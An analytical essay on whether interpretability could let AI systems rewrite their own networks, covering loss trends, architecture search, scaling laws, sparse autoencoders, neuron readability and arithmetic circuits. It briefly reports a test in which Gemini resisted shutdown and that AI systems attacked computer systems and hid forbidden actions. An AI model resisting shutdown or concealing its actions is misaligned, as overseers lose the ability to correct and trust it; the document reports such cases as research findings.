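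Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI has not fully explained the causes. Its coding agent's contribution to pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that AI-assisted research played some part. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks a more ordinary explanation should be the default. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of human research all at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of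 research, which fits both this explanation and the date of the break. Because OpenAI's chart shows only dates, Raschka asked for one of loss against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs.

The break may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has this concern, and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data. The post expresses doubt that this explains the pattern. It adds that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which could distort comparisons with the earliest models.

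Even an accurate loss curve would cover only part of AI progress. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later stages of training made the models far more capable. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Broader capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. On 5 December, METR researchers offered a hypothesis for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, which is that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

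None of these explanations involves interpretability. This is only weak evidence that interpretability played no role, because laboratories keep their best methods secret, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to protect information that could help competitors. The data are more informative about the speed that editing would have to match. At the new rate, OpenAI's loss falls as much in a year as it used to in seven. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

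### Whether search can redesign a network

Supporters of self-editing can reply, as Kokotajlo and colleagues do, that gradient descent makes only small, continuous changes, whereas the gains they hope for come from redesigning the network. Gradient descent can't add a layer or replace attention with another mechanism, and it tends to miss changes that help only when made together.

Gradient descent can build mechanisms whose parts are of little use alone, though. An induction circuit needs two attention heads working together, yet gradient descent builds it from random weights without any plan. With billions of weights to adjust, there is often some path along which each small step helps a little. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a half-built induction circuit is of little use but does no real harm. A change that does real harm until its other half is in place would be harder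 to reach.

Researchers and agents can also search over designs that gradient descent can't reach. They write a new architecture, train it and compare the results, as people have done throughout the history of deep learning. Sometimes they don't need to train a new network from scratch. Because the components of a transformer add their outputs to a running total, engineers can insert a new component that initially outputs zero, which leaves the network's behavior unchanged, and then train the network further so that it learns to use the component.

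But searching over architectures takes a lot of compute. Testing 1,000 designs at 1% of the compute of a full training run each uses as much as ten full runs, and the design that wins at small scale may disappoint at full size. Inserting a component takes less compute, but it leaves the old mechanisms in place, and the network may never learn to rely on the new one, even with further training. An editor with a full understanding of the network could replace an old mechanism with a better one and keep everything else the model had learned. Search has no equally direct way to do this, so editing has its best chance of beating search when a network needs a large replacement of this kind.

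## The view that understanding helps search without replacing it

Researchers can study the inside of a network without editing it, and use what they learn to decide which experiments to run. Training still produces the improvement. If studying existing networks lets them rule out 900 of 1,000 possible designs, testing the rest takes a tenth of the compute needed to test all 1,000. But this saving doesn't help much if they discard the best design.

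*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could narrow the range of architectural changes that researchers now explore by trial and error, which would save labour and compute. Interpretability can also guide the choice of data. In a robotics project the paper cites, researchers estimated which training demonstrations had harmed the model, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

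Orgad and colleagues concede that such successes are a small part of the field. They cite a 2024 analysis which found that when researchers cite interpretability papers, they usually don't credit those papers with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

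### Potts's reply to the bitter lesson

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks critics underrate what the field has already done. He lists several improvements that came from interpretability, and also claims that all major innovations in deep learning derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave.

Potts also answers those who use Sutton's bitter lesson against interpretability. They assume that a change based on understanding must be highly specialised, and will therefore lose to a simple method with more computation. Potts rejects the assumption, and gives the example of how transformers represent word order. Many early transformers added a vector to each token for its absolute position in the text. A model that learned these vectors from texts of 2,000 tokens has no trained vector for position 5,000. Later schemes represent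 the distance between tokens instead. In one widely used scheme, the model rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle proportional to each token's position:

difference in rotation = (position of token 1 − position of token 2) × fixed angle

Tokens at positions 3 and 5 therefore have the same relative rotation as tokens at positions 4,003 and 4,005. According to Potts, researchers found better schemes by carefully studying transformers and what these models had learned, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough. The new schemes don't conflict with Sutton's advice, because they didn't require anyone to program in knowledge of grammar or of a particular task.

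This is a good answer to the claim that insight can't last. It is weaker evidence for the value of reading networks, because Potts defines interpretability very broadly. He includes informal analysis based on intuition and rough experiments, which covers much of what any careful engineer does when a model fails.

Potts seems to apply a stricter standard to safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to users. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's standing instructions and the later stages of its training. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit, and Potts concludes that he still has no safety success to point to. But if informal analysis counts as interpretability when it improves an architecture, it should count here too. His examples therefore support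 careful analysis in general more than they support reading weights and circuits.

### A science of training

Potts also considers the view that AI is engineering and doesn't need much theory, at least while messy experiments remain the more efficient way to learn. He compares this to structural engineers working without models of wind shear. Two groups of researchers made similar arguments in 2026, but they want a theory of how training works rather than an account of one finished network.

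Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that an account of training can apply to every model the process produces. Findings about one set of weights may not carry over to the next. They cite a study that followed circuits through training and across model sizes, and found that the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent while the neurons involved changed considerably. An AI that relied on a detailed map of its own neurons might have to redraw much of it after each retraining, but what it learned about training would still be useful.

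A network's training history can also explain things that its final state doesn't. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class of object, so they seemed a promising place to start interpreting a network. Researchers then found that these neurons harmed performance, and later work explained that they were left over from an early stage of training.

Biderman and colleagues propose three increasingly difficult tests of a science of training: whether researchers can predict the result of a training run, correct a run that is going wrong, and design a run that reliably produces the properties they want. Prediction already works fairly well for the loss, through scaling laws. A common form is:

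loss ≈ floor + A / compute^b

Researchers fit the floor, A and b to a series of small runs, then use them to predict a large run's loss. Laboratories use these forecasts to plan training runs and to notice early when something has gone wrong. Other properties are harder to forecast. For example, researchers still can't reliably predict from smaller or partly trained models which passages a large model will memorise. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise concludes that deep learning has few theories that extrapolate reliably to very different conditions.

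Scaling laws have already changed how companies train models. Shovelain and McKernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, give the example of DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed its competitors because DeepMind had found a better balance between model size and training data. They treat this as an insight into how language models work. But DeepMind's researchers found the balance by training more than 400 models and comparing their losses, without needing to know what any of them had learned. They used search to gain the understanding that made later training more efficient.

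In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics". They compare it to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics would predict overall quantities such as the loss, while interpretability would explain what particular parts of a network do.

Their clearest practical example concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a value that works for a small model can be wrong for a large one. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings with width:

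learning rate = base rate × width^c

With the right exponents, the best base learning rate stays nearly the same across network widths. In an experiment on transformers, researchers could find a good value on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one. The theory strictly describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes. Simon and colleagues also admit that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning.

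Both groups consider the objection that AIs could do this research instead. Biderman and colleagues reply that automated research that nobody understands would produce new models faster but wouldn't make their failures predictable. That is a reason to worry about control, but it doesn't show that understanding would speed up progress. Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI rather than from AI alone. But as long as somebody develops the theory, the speed of improvement doesn't depend on who it is.

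### When experiments become expensive

Tinkering with models costs more as they grow, so insight into how they work may become more valuable. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* credits this argument to a conversation with people including Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that one idea in ten succeeds, so researchers need ten experiments on average to find a success. An analysis costing $10,000 doubles the success rate to one in five, which saves five experiments on average. If each experiment costs $1,000, the analysis isn't worth doing because it saves only $5,000, but if each costs $1 million, it saves $5 million.

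Cheap AI labour strengthens the argument. If an AI can do the same analysis for $100, the analysis pays for itself even when experiments cost only $1,000. But the AI could also spend its time designing better experiments, so cheap labour favours interpretability only if interpretability is the better use of that time.

The argument also assumes that thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies switch between computation and staff when relative prices change. An elasticity above 1 means the two can largely replace each other, and an elasticity of 0 means companies need them in fixed proportions.

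The elasticity of substitution between labour and computation was 2.58 when research computation was measured by its raw amount, suggesting that the two were good substitutes. A second measure counted how many experiments close to the size of the largest models each company could afford. Raw computation had become much cheaper relative to wages, but the models had grown so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. On this measure the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Experiments became more expensive, as the commenter expected, but the companies apparently did not replace them with more thought.

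Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent economic model, leaves shortages of experimental compute to future research.

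Whitfill and Wu's formula for the number of near-frontier experiments also suggests another way in which understanding could help:

near-frontier experiments = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size gives an accurate answer, x is 1,000. A company whose research compute is a third of its training compute could then run the equivalent of about 333 full-size experiments instead of a third of one. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but a science of training would aim to raise it. Understanding could then relieve a shortage of experiments even if thought can't replace them. The learning-rate method already lets researchers use small experiments to choose one setting for a full-size model.

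### The dispute over publishing

Whether researchers should publish an insight depends partly on how much it would speed up progress. Soares had called for sharing the most sensitive findings only within a trusted network. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked several researchers for their views and described three ways interpretability could make AI more capable. A finding could improve a model directly, inspire someone else's improvement, or give developers tools to test changes faster.

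Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case in which making a network more interpretable had made it more capable, and of only two papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability had been a core motivation. But they expected the effects to vary greatly from one publication to the next. A breakthrough on superposition, for instance, might lead to architectures that need a tenth of the compute, so several harmless publications would be weak evidence that the next one would be harmless too. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing riskier work to a small, trusted group first.

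The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda mostly wanted to go "full steam ahead" with interpretability. He thought it had so far done little for either capabilities or safety, mainly because researchers weren't yet very good at it. If they became good at it, he expected both to benefit, but thought interpretability would still be far better on balance than most capabilities work. In his view, worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse the field, but researchers should still ask whether a result would directly help someone build more capable models. He considered choosing what to research more important than deciding whether to publish it.

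In the comments, one participant argued that so few people worked on interpretability compared with capabilities that publishing was clearly good for relative progress. Habryka disagreed, saying he would do a good amount of interpretability research if he were trying to build general AI as fast as possible. He also thought that norms about publishing could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%. The two discussed a bet on whether leading machine-learning practitioners would put any of Chris Olah's work among the ten things most worth reading to become a better engineer. Surveying practitioners would have measured how useful they find interpretability, but not how much it speeds up progress.

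Another commenter, James Payor, described a pattern that fits the middle position. Researchers gain some understanding of a network, someone uses that understanding to design or scale up a better one, and the new network is more complicated and nobody understands it. In this account, insight speeds up each round of training but doesn't accumulate into the full understanding that self-editing would need.

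Shovelain and McKernon worry more about AIs using interpretability than about people using it. They note that GPT-4 had already helped explain individual neurons in GPT-2, and think that a model able to explain its own neurons and write code could improve itself rapidly. They advise favouring research that makes AI understandable to humans over research that helps an AI interpret itself.

The dispute also affects how to read the evidence. If researchers follow the cautious advice, they will keep their most useful insights private, and the public record will understate how much understanding has helped. Even so, the three views differ enough for public evidence to count for or against them:

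| | Understanding allows self-editing | Search beats understanding | Understanding guides search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Edits** | Targeted edits make models more capable overall | Edits mostly fix narrow faults | Edits mostly fix narrow faults, but show researchers what to change in training |
| **Architectures** | AIs replace mechanisms inside a trained network and keep the rest | Lasting designs come from trying many options | Analysis suggests designs, and training shows which ones work |
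| **Training** | Retraining becomes less important | Training produces nearly all gains, with or without insight | Training produces most gains, with fewer wasted experiments |
| **Speed** | Editing becomes faster than retraining | Progress depends mainly on compute and the number of experiments | Insight speeds up progress, but new models still have to wait for training |

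## How close interpretability is to full understanding

Readability, the first of the five premises, requires people or AIs to understand a network well enough to predict what a change would do to it. Nobody can do this for a whole large language model, and researchers disagree about how far away it is. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him interpretability was on the right track, but that AI as a whole was further ahead and advancing very quickly. Since then the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from complete understanding as their main goal. But the startup Goodfire has published evidence that networks are much easier to read than most researchers believed.

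### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations as a sum of a few recognisable features, but the sum never matches the activations exactly. To find out how much the mismatch matters, researchers feed the sum to the network's later layers in place of the real activations and measure how much the network's loss rises.

It is easy to underestimate such a rise, because the loss gets harder to lower as it approaches its floor. Suppose, for illustration, that a family of models follows this scaling law:

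loss = 1.5 + A / compute^0.15

A rise in loss from 4.0 to 4.2 then cancels the benefit of less than twice the compute, while a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 cancels the benefit of about nine times the compute. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) made this kind of conversion for the best autoencoders of the time. Inserting one at a single layer usually reduced a language model to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. To study circuits, researchers need autoencoders in several layers at once, which may do further damage. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion is uncertain because the right scaling curve is hard to find, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

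Larger autoencoders have not solved the problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the error as significant, with no sign of going away. Larger autoencoders learn new concepts that used to be part of the error, so the remaining error seems to contain real features as well as noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists further failures. For example, an autoencoder may learn different features if its training starts from different random numbers, in which case some of the features must reflect the autoencoder rather than the network.

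### Explaining one answer at a time

A dictionary of features doesn't show how a model uses them. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show this for a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model with readable features in place of neurons, then worked out which features drove which others. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active as an intermediate step before it answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

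In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those explanations covered only a small part of the model's computation. They also took the behaviour of the attention heads as given, so they didn't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. The share would probably be lower across everything the model does, since the prompts were short and the researchers had chosen them. Google DeepMind's team notes that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which is large models acting as agents and reasoning at length.

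Newer tools read out intermediate steps more reliably. Anthropic's "J-lens" translates the activations in a middle layer into the concepts the model represents there, using slopes averaged over many positions in a text. Because some positions give very noisy slopes, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations and mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, their version was better than the original at finding the concepts a model used in its reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example. The lens shows that a concept is present, but not how the model computed it.

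### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed. One of its experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect something in a model's activations. The team expected a probe built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, or making a model forget chosen knowledge. *Methodological disaster zone* adds that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a public test of methods for detecting and controlling concepts inside models.

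The autoencoders did help researchers discover things nobody had thought to look for, such as that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. But the team concluded that when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, collecting examples of it and using simpler methods worked better.

In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It would instead choose practical problems in AI safety and try the simplest method first. In one case, Gemini had resisted being shut down in a test. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

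The team still considers complete reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several, but it would be hard to achieve if the team's general picture of networks is right. In that picture, a network has some understandable structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the understandable structure but made little progress on the messy rules. An AI that rewrote itself using only the understandable structure would lose the performance that the messy rules provide.

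Anthropic's interpretability team also changed direction, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had historically worked towards fully understanding the mechanisms of models by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

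Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than disappointment. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Models also write down less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. These are good reasons to postpone complete understanding, but only weak evidence that it cannot be achieved.

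### The claim that most neurons are readable

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed impossible to interpret, and superposition was the leading explanation. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread its own evidence, some of which he helped produce at OpenAI. The most famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review.

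Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He added later architectural improvements, which others had designed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. In the retrained model, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, which the larger versions divided among several neurons. If superposition were the reason neurons are hard to interpret, the small versions should have combined unrelated things in the same neurons for lack of room.

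Researchers understand much more of the neurons in language models than they did in 2023. That year, one study scored the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job. (A neuron's activation in such models can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

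Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with one job and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

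Other researchers have supported part of this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Facts were harder to trace to individual neurons. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

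The number of neurons involved is itself a problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs for each token. Their model sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks. In each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and set the others to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. Under the scaling law above, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 cancels the benefit of about twice the compute. Even with this reduction, a model with 40 such layers would use 12,800 neurons to predict one token.

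These figures came from a single model. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many for each token. Even if single neurons stay readable as models grow, an explanation of any one prediction gets longer.

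Several experts were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, *Media Monitor* reports.

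Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they refer to different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can describe. A description such as "detects references to the *Titanic*" doesn't specify how strongly the neuron should respond to a particular sentence, or what thousands of other neurons then do with the result. The count also leaves out attention heads, and Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. A stricter test would replace every neuron's activation with one predicted from its description and measure how much worse the model gets. A network could do badly on this test even if nearly all its neurons were describable, because small errors could build up from layer to layer.

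### Having AIs do the interpreting

A large model has too many neurons for people to study one by one. If it had a million neurons and each took ten minutes, one person would need about 80 working years, while 10,000 AI agents would need about 17 hours.

OpenAI's 2023 project established the basic method. A language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model is given only the description and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word in new text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the description. Tigges and colleagues use agents to write the descriptions and test them in several ways, including predicting activations this way and writing new text to activate the neuron. They conclude that neurons can be both described and predicted.

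A description can still miss what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards the word "John", both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so anyone who relied on it would badly mispredict the effect of removing the neuron.

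Methods that don't require understanding a network's internals can also outperform methods based on interpretability. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

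Automated interpretability has improved quickly. Google DeepMind's team considers it real progress that agents can now carry out some interpretability investigations. More agents will remove the main obstacle if it is the number of parts in a network. But if the obstacle is that nobody knows what a good explanation of the whole network would look like, the agents will first have to work that out, which is much harder than labelling neurons.

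### Which levels researchers have reached

Researchers can now fairly often find where a large model performs a computation, at least for behaviours they choose to study. They have found attention heads that copy repeated text, features that represent the intermediate step "Texas" when a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, and many neurons with a recognisable function.

Researchers can predict the effects of a change only in particular cases. Google DeepMind's team cites its own finding that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in the model's activations. This correctly implied that removing the direction would stop the refusals, but the prediction concerned only the behaviour under study. To predict every side effect, researchers would also need to know everything else that uses that direction, and mature interpretability requires such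 predictions for the whole network.

Researchers have rewritten learned computations as code for very small networks with one narrow task, such as modular addition. Cammarata says his retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. But it is an image classifier that is tiny by current standards, and describing its neurons falls short of replacing them with a program that performs as well. The self-rewriting AI in *AI 2027* would have to write such a program for a frontier language model.

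### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake", which implies that each advance in understanding makes the next one harder. Their main example was the brain, in which evolution has shaped each structure for its own purpose, whereas a computer chip repeats the same few elements billions of times. If the brake also applies to neural networks, the remaining work of understanding them will be the hardest part.

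A trained network is much easier to study than a brain. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out that whoever has the computer can see every neuron, connection and activation. Researchers can also copy the network and repeat an experiment exactly. Easier measurement doesn't make the mechanisms any simpler, though, and gradient descent may have shaped each one individually, as evolution shaped those in the brain. Enlarging a sparse autoencoder turns up new concepts each time, as Allen and Greaves would predict.

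Whether cheap AI labour can overcome the slowdown depends on how steeply the amount of work rises. Suppose each round of research explains half of what is still unexplained and takes twice as much work as the round before. Ten rounds then take about 1,000 times as much work as the first and leave 0.1% unexplained, while twenty take about a million times as much and leave 0.0001%. An AI workforce a thousand times larger than today's field could do the first ten rounds but not the next ten.

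An AI that replaced only parts of itself, as RicG imagines, might not need those last rounds. The slowdown is therefore a much stronger objection to rewriting a whole network as code than to replacing parts of it.

### Whether a network can understand itself

It may seem impossible in principle for a network to understand itself fully. Its weights can store a limited amount of information, and a complete description of them would use all of that capacity, leaving none for other knowledge.

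A network can keep a description of itself outside its own weights. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. An AI agent could open one part of the weights file, run experiments on a copy of the network, write down what it found and go on to the next part. Programmers maintain operating systems with millions of lines of code in much the same way, although none of them has the whole system in mind. Self-description isn't paradoxical in general, since a short computer program can print its own source code.

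Working part by part is risky because the parts interact. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three. Most of these combinations probably don't matter, because only a fraction of the neurons are important for any given token, but the AI would need a way to tell which ones do. It could always test an edit by making it in a copy and running the copy on many inputs. That requires no theory of the interactions, but an AI that had to choose most of its edits this way would be improving itself by search.

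## Whether trained networks contain waste that understanding could remove

Testing the second premise, that trained networks contain removable waste, requires comparing a mechanism that researchers have worked out with a better method. Both are available for arithmetic, because people know exact algorithms for it.

### Modular addition

The clearest case is the small transformer that learned modular addition with Fourier transforms. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it had to generalise to the rest.

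It learned to treat addition as rotation. The network places each number on several circles, and on the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/113. It stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, then combines the angles for a and b with a standard identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

Finally it gives every possible answer c a score:

score of c ≈ sum over k of (strength of k × cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113))

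The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. When c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so every term is cos(2πk), which equals 1 for any whole number k. If the five frequencies are equally strong, 17 scores 5, while 18 scores about −2. The network needs several frequencies because one alone barely separates some answers. With only k = 14, the answer 25 would score 0.998, almost the same as 17's score of 1, but with all five frequencies it scores about 1.4.

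The network has roughly 226,000 weights for a task a programmer would write as `(a + b) % 113`. This difference doesn't necessarily mean the trained network is wasteful. The researchers chose the number of weights before training began, and a transformer has no instruction for remainders, so it has to compute them using multiplications and simple units.

Nanda and colleagues also found waste in a stricter sense. When they replaced the network's real scores with the formula, fitting only the five strengths, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The parts of the scores that the formula left out had been making the predictions slightly worse. Understanding the network had let them improve it, which supports the premise, but the gain had no practical value because the network already gave the right answer a typical probability of about 0.9999998.

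By then, training had removed most of the waste. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the rotation circuit alongside the memorised answers, and then it shed those answers. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking the weights, caused this shift because the rotation circuit could solve the task with smaller weights than memorising needed. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never generalised.

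### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and the method they learn is less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and finds that they use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many simple rules. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but many of them raise the score of 158 a little. Together, such rules usually give the correct answer the highest score.

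About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for the model to do a given operation, and 91% of these fitted a rule the researchers could recognise. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy did not fall further because other rules still supported the right answer.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found more order in three similar models. The models represent a number partly as a position along a line, which gives its rough size, and partly as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 47 and 38, a model can combine 7 and 8 on the circle of ten to get a last digit of 5, and use the circle of a hundred to get 85. The method resembles the one for modular addition but is less exact. The models got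 between 77% and 98% of sums right for numbers up to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' positions.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle of two will respond to even numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a heuristic. They accept that the circles play a part but think the whole mechanism is more complicated. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mixture. According to a blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one of the model's features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5, like an entry in a lookup table.

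Language models add much less reliably than a calculator, especially when the numbers are long. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of error accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's: lining up the digits wrongly, and getting a borderline carry wrong, such as carrying a 1 from a column that adds up to 9.

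The carrying errors looked like independent accidents. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is

chance of no carrying error = (1 − p)^n

If a network has an independent 2% chance of getting each borderline carry wrong, it has only a 67% chance of getting all 20 right in a calculation that contains 20. An exact circuit would make no such errors and would work at any length the network could hold.

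So the premise is true for addition, because the mechanism is needlessly narrow and a better one exists. There is also some reason to think an editor could remove the old one cleanly. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports earlier findings that removing a model's arithmetic neurons ruins its arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected. But *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) questions whether researchers have found the right circuits. Carrying is essential to addition and even leading models have difficulty with it, so the known circuits may be incidental to how the models add, and an editor who relied on them could replace the wrong part.

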